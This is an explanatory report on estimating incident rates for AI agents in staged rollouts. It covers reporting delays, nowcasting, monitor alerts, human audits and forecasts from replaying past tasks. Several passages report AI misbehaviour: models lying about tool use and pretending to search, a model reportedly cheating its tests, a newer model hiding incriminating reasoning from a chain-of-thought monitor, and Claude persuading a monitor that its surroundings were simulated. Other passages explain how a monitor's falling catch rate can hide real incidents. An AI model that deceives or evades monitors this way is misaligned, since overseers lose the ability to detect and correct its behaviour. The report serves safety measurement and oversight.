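At the end of week 4, the developer's reports cover only some of the 1.5 million tasks, so it should divide the number of reports by the number of tasks covered, called the effective exposure. Reports for week 1 are 90% complete, so that week contributes 90,000 of its 100,000 tasks. Week 2 contributes 140,000, week 3 contributes 160,000 and week 4 contributes 80,000, for a total of 470,000. Dividing the average of 18.8 reports by 470,000 gives the true rate of 40 per million.

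This works because of a property called Poisson thinning. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the number in any week follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Suppose each incident has the same chance of having reached the data by today. The number of reports then also follows a Poisson distribution, with its average multiplied by that chance. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2025) uses this property to model events and their delays together. For week 4 of the rollout, the average number of reports is 800,000 tasks × 40 incidents per million × 10%, or 3.2. The total number of reports across all weeks also follows a Poisson distribution, whose average is the true rate times the effective exposure.

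A developer that has received 19 reports would estimate a rate of about 40 per million, with a 95% interval from 24 to 63. This whole interval is above the limit, whereas the uncorrected interval from the same 19 reports was entirely below it.

The effective exposure also indicates how much the developer has learned from each week, and it shows that expanding quickly does not produce evidence quickly when reports are slow. Week 4 has more than half of the rollout's tasks but only 17% of the effective exposure, which is less than week 1 has with an eighth as many tasks.

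Public-health researchers use the same calculation for fatality ratios. *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* gives Nishiura and colleagues' correction as total deaths divided by a weighted sum of daily cases, where each day's weight is the share of eventual deaths expected by now.

The developer can also correct the rate by scaling up each week's reports separately. If week 4 has three reports and is 10% complete, the nowcast for that week is 30 incidents. The developer then adds up the nowcasts for every week and divides by all 1.5 million tasks. On average this also gives 40 per million, but it is less precise. One extra report in week 4 adds ten incidents to the nowcast and raises the estimated rate by 6.7 per million, while the same report raises the estimate from effective exposure by only 2.1. Over many repetitions of the example, the standard deviation (the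 typical size of the error) is about 13 per million for the separate nowcasts and about 9 for effective exposure. The separate nowcasts are still useful when the rate may have changed from week to week, because effective exposure assumes a constant rate.

### Estimating completeness from past incidents

In practice, the developer has to estimate its completeness figures from older incidents, and for each one it needs the date it happened and the date its report arrived. *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak*, which describes work by New York City's health department, lists these two dates as the data its method requires.

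The date when an event first appeared in a database can be hard to recover later. Each record in the conflict database has a timestamp, but it changes whenever anyone edits the record. Razakason and colleagues therefore had to download the whole database every Sunday for eleven months and compare successive copies. Many incident trackers also have a "last updated" field, so a developer that wants to estimate its delays later should store the date of first confirmation separately and never overwrite it.

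With both dates, the developer can sort past incidents by week of occurrence and by how long their reports took. Epidemiologists call the resulting table a reporting triangle because the cells for longer delays in the most recent weeks are still empty. In this invented example for an older agent from the same developer, each number is the total reports received so far for incidents in that week.

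| Week of occurrence | End of the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Three weeks later | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 14 | 18 | |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 14 | | |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | | | |
| 6 | 3 | | | | |

The most common way to fill the gaps is the chain-ladder method. It comes from insurance, where companies have to set aside money for accidents that have happened but that customers haven't claimed for yet. The method compares neighbouring columns, using only the weeks that have a number in both.

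1. Weeks 1 to 5 had 10 reports by the end of the same week and 40 one week later, a ratio of 4.
2. Weeks 1 to 4 had 32 reports after one week and 56 after two, a ratio of 1.75.
3. Weeks 1 to 3 had 42 reports after two weeks and 54 after three, a ratio of 1.29.
4. Weeks 1 and 2 had 36 reports after three weeks and 40 after four, a ratio of 1.11.

If no reports arrive after four weeks, completeness at four weeks is 100%. Completeness at three weeks is then 100% ÷ 1.11, or 90%. At two weeks it is 90% ÷ 1.29, or 70%, and at one week it is 70% ÷ 1.75, or 40%. At the end of the week the incidents occurred, it is 40% ÷ 4, or 10%. The developer has used these figures for its new agent. For the old agent, the nowcast for week 5 is 8 ÷ 40%, or 20 incidents, and for week 6 it is 3 ÷ 10%, or 30.

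*Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011* (Höhle and an der Heiden) describes a statistical version of this method that Lawless published in 1994. Lawless's version calculates what share of the incidents reported within a certain time took exactly that long to be reported. In the table, weeks 1 and 2 had 40 reports within four weeks, four of which took the full four weeks. That is 10%, so completeness at three weeks is 90%, the same as before. Lawless also supplied a margin of error, which uses the normal distribution and therefore suits large counts better than small ones.

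Höhle and an der Heiden developed Bayesian versions. A Bayesian method starts with probability distributions describing what the researcher expects the number of incidents and the delays to be, and updates them as data arrive. It gives a probability for each possible number of incidents. Their most elaborate model assumed that the number of cases changes smoothly from day to day and allowed for a change in the delays on a known date.

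### How accurate nowcasts are

Public-health researchers have tested nowcasts thoroughly, because they can compare them with the complete data once it arrives. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a chain-ladder method on German Covid-19 hospital admissions from November 2021 to April 2022. Their software sets the width of its intervals by making the nowcasts it would have made on past dates and measuring their errors. The 50% intervals contained the later count 55% of the time and the 95% intervals 96% of the time, close to ideal.

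By default, the method uses a history three times as long as the longest delay. With delays of up to four weeks, a developer would need 12 weeks of records, which a four-week rollout can't provide. The developer would have to use incidents from an earlier product or version and assume that the delays are similar.

Other methods did worse on the same German data. Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025) found in *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* that most of the eight models they examined gave intervals that were too narrow. Rescaling the nowcasts according to their past errors improved almost every model, but a plain average of all eight beat each of them even after rescaling. Johnson and colleagues also found a bug in the code of an earlier published method, and fixing it reduced the national error score by about 12%. A developer should therefore check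 its nowcasts against its own later data before relying on them at a gate.

The incident rate is hardest to correct for the most recent periods. In their study of Germany's 2011 outbreak of a food-borne infection that caused kidney failure in hundreds of people, Höhle and an der Heiden left the latest three days out of their evaluation because chance affected those nowcasts too much for them to be published. In *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) describe a project in which teams estimate the share of infections from each Covid variant, and note that there are rarely any data for the last week or two.

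The invented rollout has the same problem. Suppose the developer has four reports for week 1 and three for week 4, and that it considered every total equally plausible beforehand. It expects to have received 90% of week 1's reports by now, so the true total for that week is almost certainly between four and seven. It expects to have received only 10% of week 4's, so that week's total could be anywhere from about 11 to 84.

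Incomplete data from the latest weeks can still improve an estimate. *An application of nowcasting methods*, a study of norovirus in England, compared nowcasts with a method that dropped the incomplete days and projected the older trend forward. The nowcasts were more accurate, though their accuracy depended on how consistently laboratories reported. Effective exposure is a reasonable compromise because it uses the latest weeks but gives them little weight.

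Corrected estimates can also be unreliable when the rate changes suddenly. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) compared two methods for estimating how fast influenza was spreading in the 2023/24 season. The intervals from EpiNow2, an established method, contained its own later estimate only 76% of the time. They became much wider when the epidemic turned in late December and still missed the lowest point. The other method's 95% intervals contained its later estimate 96% of the time. Estimating the rate of transmission is harder than counting cases, so the 76% may overstate the problem for incident counts. But a new rollout stage can cause a similarly sudden change in the incident rate, which is when a developer would most want reliable intervals.

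More complicated models don't always help. MacArthur and colleagues found that a simple baseline that pooled data from the whole country did as well as most of the five models they tested, or slightly better. The models' accuracy varied more in places with less data. An agent in a staged rollout might have 19 reports in total, so a developer may not do as well as Johnson and colleagues did with hospital admissions for all of Germany. Little of this evidence concerns AI systems. Abraham and colleagues apply a delay correction to counts from the AI Incident Database, but treat the results as patterns of reporting, not true rates.

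### When the correction fails

The simplest estimate of the reporting delay is the average delay of all incidents reported so far. In a growing rollout, this average is too short because most incidents with long delays have not been reported yet. In the invented example, the 19 incidents reported by the end of week 4 have an average delay of just under one week, counted from the end of the week in which they occurred. The true average is 1.9 weeks. A developer that used the delays of these 19 reports as its completeness schedule would estimate its effective exposure at about 853,000 tasks and calculate a rate of 22 per million, barely over the limit.

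The chain-ladder method avoids most of this error, but it can't detect delays longer than the period its records cover. If the developer applied it only to data from the four weeks of the rollout, the data would include no reports more than three weeks late, so the method would treat completeness at three weeks as 100%. Its estimate would be 36 per million instead of 40. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* recommends choosing the longest delay from knowledge of how the reporting system works, especially early in an outbreak, when the observed delays are a poor guide.

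The correction assumes that reports arrive as quickly now as they did in the past, which is doubtful during a rollout. In the example, volume grows eightfold in three weeks, and the team that reviews possible incidents probably does not grow as fast. If the longer queue makes every report arrive one week later than usual, only 7.6 reports on average will have arrived by the end of week 4. Dividing by the usual effective exposure of 470,000 gives 16 per million, so the agent passes the gate again, and the developer believes the rate has been corrected.

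Publicity can have the opposite effect. During the German outbreak, *Timeliness of Surveillance during Outbreak of Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infection* found that the median time from a patient's first symptoms to notification of the local health department fell from 9 or 10 days to 5 once officials recognised the cluster of cases. Officials had also asked to receive reports of suspected cases directly, without the usual quality checks. Several AI developers searched their old records after the news of July 2026, and users may report problems sooner when a story is in the press. If every report in the invented example came one week sooner, the developer would have about 35 reports at the end of week 4 and would estimate a rate of 75 per million, nearly double the true rate.

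The German data also show that a method can do well because its errors cancel. For the most recent days, a method that ignored right truncation did better than one that allowed for it. Ignoring truncation makes delays look too short, which partly offset the error caused by real delays getting shorter. When Höhle and an der Heiden simulated the same outbreak with constant delays, the method that allowed for truncation was better throughout.

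A developer can look for a change in delays by comparing the newest rows of its reporting triangle with the older ones. If weeks usually gain 30 percentage points of completeness in their first week and the last two have gained much less, the review queue has probably slowed. The number of suspected incidents waiting for review, which the developer also knows, is more direct evidence. One remedy is to estimate delays only from recent weeks, which helped slightly in the German outbreak but leaves fewer incidents to learn from. Johnson and colleagues found that halving the history made the error score 8% worse and doubling it made the score 6% better.

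Reporting delays can depend on the kind of incident. In the conflict data, events with more deaths entered the database sooner, and explosions and other remote attacks generally took longer than battles or protests. Severe AI incidents could be reported faster or slower than average. Users may report a serious harm at once, while a breach of an outside system might go unnoticed until someone reads old logs. If the gate has a separate limit for severe incidents, correcting their rate with the overall completeness can give badly wrong results. Suppose five severe incidents occurred in the 1.5 million tasks and all five reached the data immediately. Their true rate is 3.3 per million, but dividing by the overall effective exposure gives 10.6. If severe incidents reach the data more slowly than average, the estimate will be too low.

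Severe incidents could have their own reporting triangle, but there may be too few of them to fill it. Even so, using delays from a larger group can be worse than using the little data available. In Germany, reports of hospital admissions took an average of 3.7 days for children under five and 5.9 days for adults aged 35 to 59. When Johnson and colleagues applied the national delays to the youngest group, which had the fewest cases, the error score more than doubled.

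When incidents are rare, a recent week may have no reports yet. Dividing zero by the week's completeness gives a nowcast of zero incidents, however incomplete the week is. The Lawless method also attaches no uncertainty to that zero. In the German outbreak, its 95% intervals missed the true count 16% of the time, compared with 5% for the corresponding Bayesian method.

By the end of the first week of the invented rollout, the developer can expect 0.4 reports, so the chance that it has none is about two in three. Its effective exposure is only 10,000 tasks, so with no reports it can rule out rates above about 300 per million with 95% confidence, which is far above the limit of 20. If it wrongly used all 100,000 tasks, it would think it could rule out rates above 30.

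Nishiura and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for swine flu in the United States, when there were 42 confirmed cases and no deaths. After allowing for the delay, they could conclude only that the fatality ratio was below 21.2%. Treating all 42 outcomes as final would have lowered that upper bound to 6.9%.

A Bayesian estimate is more useful here if the developer has a reasonable expectation from earlier versions or tests. The developer can treat that expectation as earlier data, such as 2 incidents in 100,000 tasks, and add the new evidence to it. After a first week without reports, the estimate falls from 20 to about 18 incidents per million tasks (2 in 110,000). This small change is appropriate because the developer has learned very little. The result depends on the starting assumption, and a developer eager to expand the rollout could choose one that is too optimistic.

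Incidents may also come in clusters, as when a single bug causes ten failures in an afternoon. The Poisson distribution then understates how much the count can vary. For mpox, New York's health department used a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more variation. If the 19 reports in the rollout came from two or three bugs, the interval of 24 to 63 per million is too narrow.

**Reports that arrive very late or never.** The developer in the example assumes that every report arrives within four weeks. If a fifth of incidents take longer, its estimate will be 32 per million instead of 40, and a table that stops at four weeks won't show the error. Long reporting delays are common. In the conflict data, about 84% of events had arrived within 20 weeks and about 90% within 100, although the slowest ones came largely from bulk additions of old records. An earlier comparison of the German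 nowcasts judged them against hospital counts fixed 100 days after the last nowcast. The counts kept rising after that date, and Amaral and colleagues instead used each day's count as it stood 40 days later.

An incident that nobody reports never appears in the reporting triangle, so the corrected rate leaves it out too. Nishiura and colleagues say their method corrects only for delay, not for cases that doctors never diagnose.

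## Using faster signals than confirmed incidents

At the end of week 4 of the hypothetical rollout, the developer has about three incident reports on that week's 800,000 tasks, too few for any correction to help much. But it can use other data about those tasks, some of it available within minutes of a task finishing, as proxy signals. A proxy signal may be only loosely related to confirmed harm, so the developer has to measure that relationship before relying on the signal at a gate.

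### Signals available within hours

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | How it can differ from confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from automated monitors | Behaviour that looks dangerous to the monitor | Seconds to hours | Most alerts may be false, and the monitor misses what it doesn't recognise |
| User complaints | Harm that a user notices and bothers to report | Hours to weeks | Users rarely see harm to outsiders, and publicity changes how many complain |
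| Near misses, such as blocked commands | Dangerous actions that a safeguard or a person stopped | At once, if the safeguard keeps a log | A stricter safeguard records more near misses and lets through less harm |
| A sample of logs graded by a model | The share of ordinary tasks that the grading model marks as bad | Hours to a day | The grader makes mistakes, and a small sample may contain no rare harms |
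| Past tasks replayed on the new version | How the new version would have handled old requests | Before release | Simulated surroundings and old requests may not match real use |

Monitors usually give the fastest signal. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI monitors all internal use in which the model calls tools, and the monitoring system pages staff who can stop the work. OpenAI added a similar system for customers' tool use when it released the model.

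Near misses can provide a signal almost as quickly. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it judges unsafe, so each block leaves a dated record. The number of blocks may also rise because the second model has become stricter, even if the agent is no worse.

Complaints can overstate or understate how often problems occur. OpenAI tests its models for factual errors on conversations that users have flagged, and warns that error rates in those conversations will be much higher than in ordinary use. Complaints are likely to understate harm to outsiders, since a customer whose agent breaks into someone else's server may never know.

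Developers can replay known failures to see whether a fix works, as OpenAI did before restoring access to the long-task model it paused in 2026. But to estimate how often failures occur, they need to replay a random sample of ordinary tasks.

### Correcting a fast signal with a checked sample

A developer can correct a fast signal by having people check a random sample of tasks, measuring the signal's average error on that sample, and removing the error from the estimate for all tasks. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose each task has a signal of 1 if the monitor raised an alert and 0 if it didn't, and each checked task has a verdict of 1 if reviewers confirmed an incident and 0 if they didn't. Then

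corrected rate = average signal over all tasks + average of (verdict − signal) over the checked sample

The difference in brackets is −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a missed incident and 0 when the monitor was right.

This simple version works badly when alerts are rare. Suppose the monitor in the invented example raises 1,000 alerts in week 4. A random sample of 400 tasks out of 800,000 would have about a 60% chance of containing no alerts at all. The developer should therefore check a larger share of the alerts than of the other tasks, and give each checked task a weight that makes up for the difference:

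corrected rate = (1/*N*) × [sum of *F* over all tasks + sum of (*Y* − *F*)/*π* over checked tasks]

*N* is the number of tasks, *F* is the signal, *Y* is the verdict and *π* is the chance that reviewers would pick a given task. The calculation for week 4 follows.

1. The 1,000 alerts come to 1,250 per million tasks, more than 60 times the limit.
2. Reviewers check 400 alerts chosen at random, so *π* is 0.4. They confirm 10 incidents and find 390 false alarms.
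3. Each false alarm contributes −1 ÷ 0.4, or −2.5, and together they contribute −975.
4. The corrected number of incidents is 1,000 − 975, or 25, which is about 31 per million tasks.

Dividing the 10 confirmed incidents by 320,000 tasks (40% of the week's total) gives the same answer. Checking 40% of the alerts is like having reports that are 40% complete, except that the developer doesn't have to wait another week for them. The 95% interval runs from 15 to 57 per million. Three ordinary reports for the same week, at 10% completeness, would give an interval from 8 to 110 per million.

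The estimate still leaves out any incident the monitor missed, and checking a small sample of unflagged tasks does little to correct this. If reviewers checked 2,000 of the 799,000 unflagged tasks and found no incidents, they could rule out only rates of missed incidents above about 1,500 per million. If they found one, it would count as about 400 incidents and raise the estimate by 500 per million. They would need about 150,000 checks without finding an incident to show that the monitor was missing fewer than 20 per million.

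Estimating the monitor's catch rate from older incidents takes less work and also allows for missed incidents. The developer's previous agent had 40 incidents in the two weeks with complete reports. If the monitor had flagged 30 of them, its catch rate would be 75%, and the developer could divide 31 by 0.75 to get about 42 per million, close to the true rate of 40. The interval would be about 20 to 77, or slightly wider after allowing for uncertainty in the 75%. The developer should estimate the catch rate from incidents found in other ways, such as by customers or outside researchers. Including incidents that staff found only because the monitor flagged them would make the estimate too high.

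Checking more alerts narrows the interval. If reviewers checked all 1,000 alerts and confirmed 24 incidents, the estimate would be 40 per million with an interval of about 26 to 60, entirely above the limit of 20.

### When the checks themselves come back late

Reviewers need time, so some checks may be unfinished when the developer has to decide. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a similar problem, finding the best of several versions of a service, such as a chatbot, when a language model scores every case for about a cent and a human audit costs about 20 cents.

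They prove that if the scoring model favours some versions over others, no number of model scores alone can reliably identify the best version. Auditing only the doubtful cases and averaging the results also fails, because those cases aren't typical. The weights in the formula above correct for this, provided that every case has some chance of being audited and the developer records that chance when requesting an audit.

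Until an audit comes back, the estimate relies on the model's score for that case. To allow for this, Ao and colleagues widen the interval on each side by

*P* ÷ (*π*<sub>min</sub> × *N*)

where *P* is the number of pending audits, *N* is the number of cases scored so far and *π*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest chance of an audit that any case had. An audit can change a case's score by at most 1 and has a weight of at most 1/*π*<sub>min</sub>, so the expression is the most that the pending audits could shift the average. With 10 audits pending among 1,000 cases and a minimum chance of 10%, the interval grows by 0.1 on each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10 pending among 10,000 cases, it grows by 0.01.

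Widening the intervals to account for pending audits doesn't require any assumption about how long audits take. Correcting for completeness goes wrong if reports slow down, and leaving pending audits out makes the rate too low if reviewers take longest over real incidents. The intervals also stay valid however often the developer checks them, as do the sequential tests that developers can use to decide whether to expand.

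In the experiments with late audits, the method had to choose between a model that got almost every answer right and one that got about 7% right. It chose correctly in all 60 trials, under three patterns of delay. Its intervals contained the true values throughout in 95% to 100% of trials, against a target of 90%. Delays typically added between zero and three rounds of testing. These results show that the intervals remain valid under delay, but they give little evidence about close comparisons because the two models were so far apart.

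Results were mixed in other experiments, which had no delays. On customer-support tickets, the method found the best of three set-ups in all 40 trials while auditing about 10% of cases. It picked the best of six language models from human judgements of their conversations only 32% of the time. The best models performed similarly, and the scoring model and the human judges may have valued different qualities.

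These experiments all measured fairly common outcomes, and each pending audit matters much more when harms are rare. In the invented rollout, where 40% of alerts go to reviewers, each pending audit widens the interval by 1 ÷ (0.4 × 800,000), or about 3 per million. Six pending audits would widen it by almost as much as the whole limit, so the developer would do better to wait for reviewers to finish before deciding.

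In a November 2026 revision of their paper, Ao and colleagues add a way to reduce auditing. They show that a single human label, such as the correct category for a customer's request, can be enough to grade several system versions' answers to the same case. A developer that replays old tasks on both its current and new versions could compare them with one set of labels.

### Forecasts before release and rates after it

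Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared replay forecasts with what happened after release. The OpenAI researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of tools. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

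Across the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases, the study's 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. Much of the correlation exists because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

Predicting change is a harder test. Replay got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, and it beat that assumption mainly where rates had changed a lot. Selected results, given as rates per 100,000 replies, show how uneven its accuracy was.

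| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The last forecast was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 categories and too high for 7, whereas a cautious developer would rather they were too high than too low. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real product, and calculate that with a perfect copy of the product the largest error would have been about 2.5 times. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

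With errors of this size, a forecast of 15 incidents per million gives little assurance that the true rate is below a limit of 20. The "observed" rates also come from a model's grades rather than confirmed harm, so both the forecast and the observed rates would omit any problem that the graders can't recognise.

Like other tests before release, a replay can be too small to catch rare harms. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around this by estimating how likely each test question is to draw out a bad answer, even if it doesn't do so when asked once. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so the risk can be extrapolated to larger sets. When 900 questions were used to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. With a margin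 that wide, the forecast for a true rate of 40 per million could be anywhere from 4 to 400 per million. The larger sets came from the same source as the smaller ones, so the study didn't test the method on a real release.

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because its tools depend on files and services that have since changed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, using a language model to simulate the tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies as serious misbehaviour, against 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When a separate model was asked to pick out the real record from the simulated one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI treats the result as an extra indication of risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for customers.

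Developers still have to decide what to do with an unfavourable forecast. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that replay had shown more misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI called the absolute number low. A limit set in advance would have made clear whether it was low enough.

### When the signal stops tracking harm

A new model version can change how easily a monitor detects misbehaviour. The monitor used in the Astra comparison judges misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, and that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less, that its misbehaviour is harder to detect, or both.

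If a monitor caught 75% of serious misbehaviour in one model and 35% in the next, flags would fall by 53%, the same fall that OpenAI measured, even if behaviour did not change. These catch rates are hypothetical, and other evidence suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. In simulated workplaces, where OpenAI counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data, Astra misbehaved in 3.0% of tests and Sol in 8.0%. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* is more sceptical, arguing that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

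Suppose an update in week 4 of the invented rollout cuts the monitor's catch rate from 75% to 30%, while the agent's true rate stays at 40 per million. Reviewers who check every alert confirm about 10 incidents instead of 24. The developer still divides by the old 75% and gets about 16 per million, which is under the limit. Checking more alerts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the monitor never flagged the missing incidents. The developer would learn of it only as slower reports came in from customers and outsiders. A low corrected rate is therefore weak evidence, straight after an update, that the true rate is under the limit. A high corrected rate is still a good reason to hold the rollout, because reviewers have confirmed the incidents behind it.

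Teams can also make a signal less reliable by optimizing for it. If engineers fix the cases that a monitor flags, or train the model on them, alerts can fall faster than incidents. Williams and colleagues report that between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, unsafe answers to OpenAI's difficult prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. Replay had also forecast a fall. The study doesn't establish the cause, so tuning may not explain the difference.

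One protection is to keep some of the evidence from the people improving the system. OpenAI takes half the prompts for its jailbreak tests (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) from an automated attacker that it didn't use in training. At a gate, a random sample of human checks can serve the same purpose if the engineers don't see the cases. Ao and colleagues also recommend routinely tracking the gap between model scores and human verdicts, and auditing every type of case at some minimum rate. Without that minimum, a team might stop auditing a type of case because the monitor rarely flags it, and never learn that the monitor had stopped working there.

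A monitor that has crashed also produces zero alerts. The developer can catch this by recording how many tasks the monitor processed as well as how many it flagged. These counts don't reveal whether a running monitor can detect the problem. To test that, the developer can plant known incidents in the logs and count how many the monitor finds. If it finds 20 out of 20, its catch rate for incidents of that kind is probably above 86%.

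Only false alarms and synthetic cases made to check the monitor have ever triggered OpenAI's most serious category, which covers actions that belong to a broader harmful plan. The absence of such flags in Astra's replay is therefore reassuring only to the extent that those synthetic cases are realistic. Anthropic's offline monitor, which accepted Claude's claim that its surroundings were simulated, might well have passed a test made up of simpler cases.

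## When the system or its users have changed since the incidents

Even with every report on last month's incidents, a developer can misjudge next week's risk if the system or its users have changed. If the developer in the invented example waited until all 60 or so incidents from the first four weeks had been reported, and then replaced the agent's underlying model, it would have a good estimate of the old agent's incident rate but know very little about the new agent's.

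Correcting for delay can make the problem worse, because effective exposure counts the oldest weeks most fully, and those weeks are least like the present.

### Four kinds of change

A new model version can raise or lower the incident rate, and developers often can't predict which. In OpenAI's replay study, some kinds of misbehaviour were more common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2 and others were less common. The most reliable way to find out is to run both versions on the same kinds of task at the same time.

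New safeguards should lower the incident rate, and new tools usually raise it because each task offers more ways to do damage. An agent that gains the ability to make payments can cause incidents that were impossible before, so its earlier record contains no data on them. A developer can check whether a new safeguard works by sorting incidents by kind. If it does, the incidents it targets should become rarer while the others stay about the same.

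Safeguards also affect what the developer counts. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. A developer that counted blocks as near misses would record a large fall in near misses. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, to organisations it has verified. Because the two versions have different safeguards and users, they probably have different incident rates.

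When the public replaces vetted testers, the true incident rate will often rise because of misuse and careless instructions. The measured rate may rise less, because members of the public are less likely to know how to report a problem. The true rate can fall instead if the testers were trying to provoke failures.

Suppose that in the invented rollout vetted testers did all the tasks in weeks 1 and 2, with a true rate of 5 incidents per million tasks, and the public did all the tasks in weeks 3 and 4, with a true rate of 30. By the end of week 4, the testers' 230,000 effective tasks have produced an average of 1.15 reports, and the public's 240,000 an average of 7.2. Dividing the total by 470,000 gives about 18 per million, which is under the limit of 20, although the people who will use the system in the next stage have a rate of 30. The combined rate is this low because the testers account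 for nearly half of the effective exposure, though they did only a fifth of the tasks. Calculating a separate rate for each group would reveal the difference, but the public's rate would rest on only about seven reports.

The incident rate can change even if the developer changes nothing, because people learn. Attackers share techniques that work, which pushes the rate up. Ordinary users learn which requests go wrong and avoid them, which pushes it down, but they may also come to trust the agent and stop checking its work, which would push it up. If users' experience is the cause, people in their first week of use should have about the same rate regardless of when they joined, and long-standing users should have a different rate. Attackers' learning is more likely to show up as the same technique appearing across unrelated accounts.

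### How fast versions change

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes release dates for the models in its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The table covers two product lines and leaves out specialised models such as GPT-5.3 Codex.

| Version | Released | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 70 |
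| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 49 |

The lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. That figure measures competition between companies, not how often one company replaces its own model, but the gaps in the table are similar, at 6 to 12 weeks. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counted 44 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November. OpenAI released 14 of them, though some were smaller versions that did not replace one another.

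Incidents often take as long to surface as a version takes to be replaced, and developers needed more than six weeks to find most of the dated 2026 cases. By the time Anthropic discovered the January breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, it had released Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Abraham and colleagues give an average reporting delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. That is two to four times the gaps in the table, though the delay should be shorter in a developer's own records.

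Suppose people use a version steadily for seven weeks before a new one replaces it. If reporting delays are exponentially distributed and average six weeks, about 41% of the old version's incidents will have been reported on the day it is replaced. With an average delay of 170 days, the figure is 13%.

Old versions also stay in use after new ones appear. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic has said it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. An incident report that arrives today could therefore concern any of several versions.

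### Counting old data at a fraction

Developers of self-driving cars face the same question when they change the software or move to a new city. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of either reusing the old safety record in full or discarding it. Full reuse can make assessors overconfident, and discarding the record wastes information that was expensive to collect.

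The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, is an intermediate option that gives old data a weight *w* between 0 and 1. For incident counts, this means multiplying both the old reports and the old effective exposure by *w*, then adding the new reports and exposure.

Consider another invented agent. Its old version has 2 reports over 1 million effective tasks, and its new version has none over 50,000. A flat prior treats every rate as equally plausible before any data arrive. The probability of each possible rate *r* for the new version, in incidents per million, is then proportional to

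*r*<sup>2*w*</sup> × exp(−(0.05 + *w*) × *r*)

This is a gamma distribution, and the 95% upper bound is the rate with 95% of the probability below it.

| Weight on the old data | Reports counted | Effective tasks counted | 95% upper bound, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,050,000 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 550,000 | 9 |
| 1/10 | 0.2 | 150,000 | 22 |
| 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 60 |

The new version meets a limit of 20 per million if the earlier data get full or half weight, and fails if they get a tenth or none. The result changes at a weight of about 0.12. The new version's own data are weak evidence, because even with a true rate of exactly 20 per million, it would have a 37% chance of producing no reports from 50,000 effective tasks.

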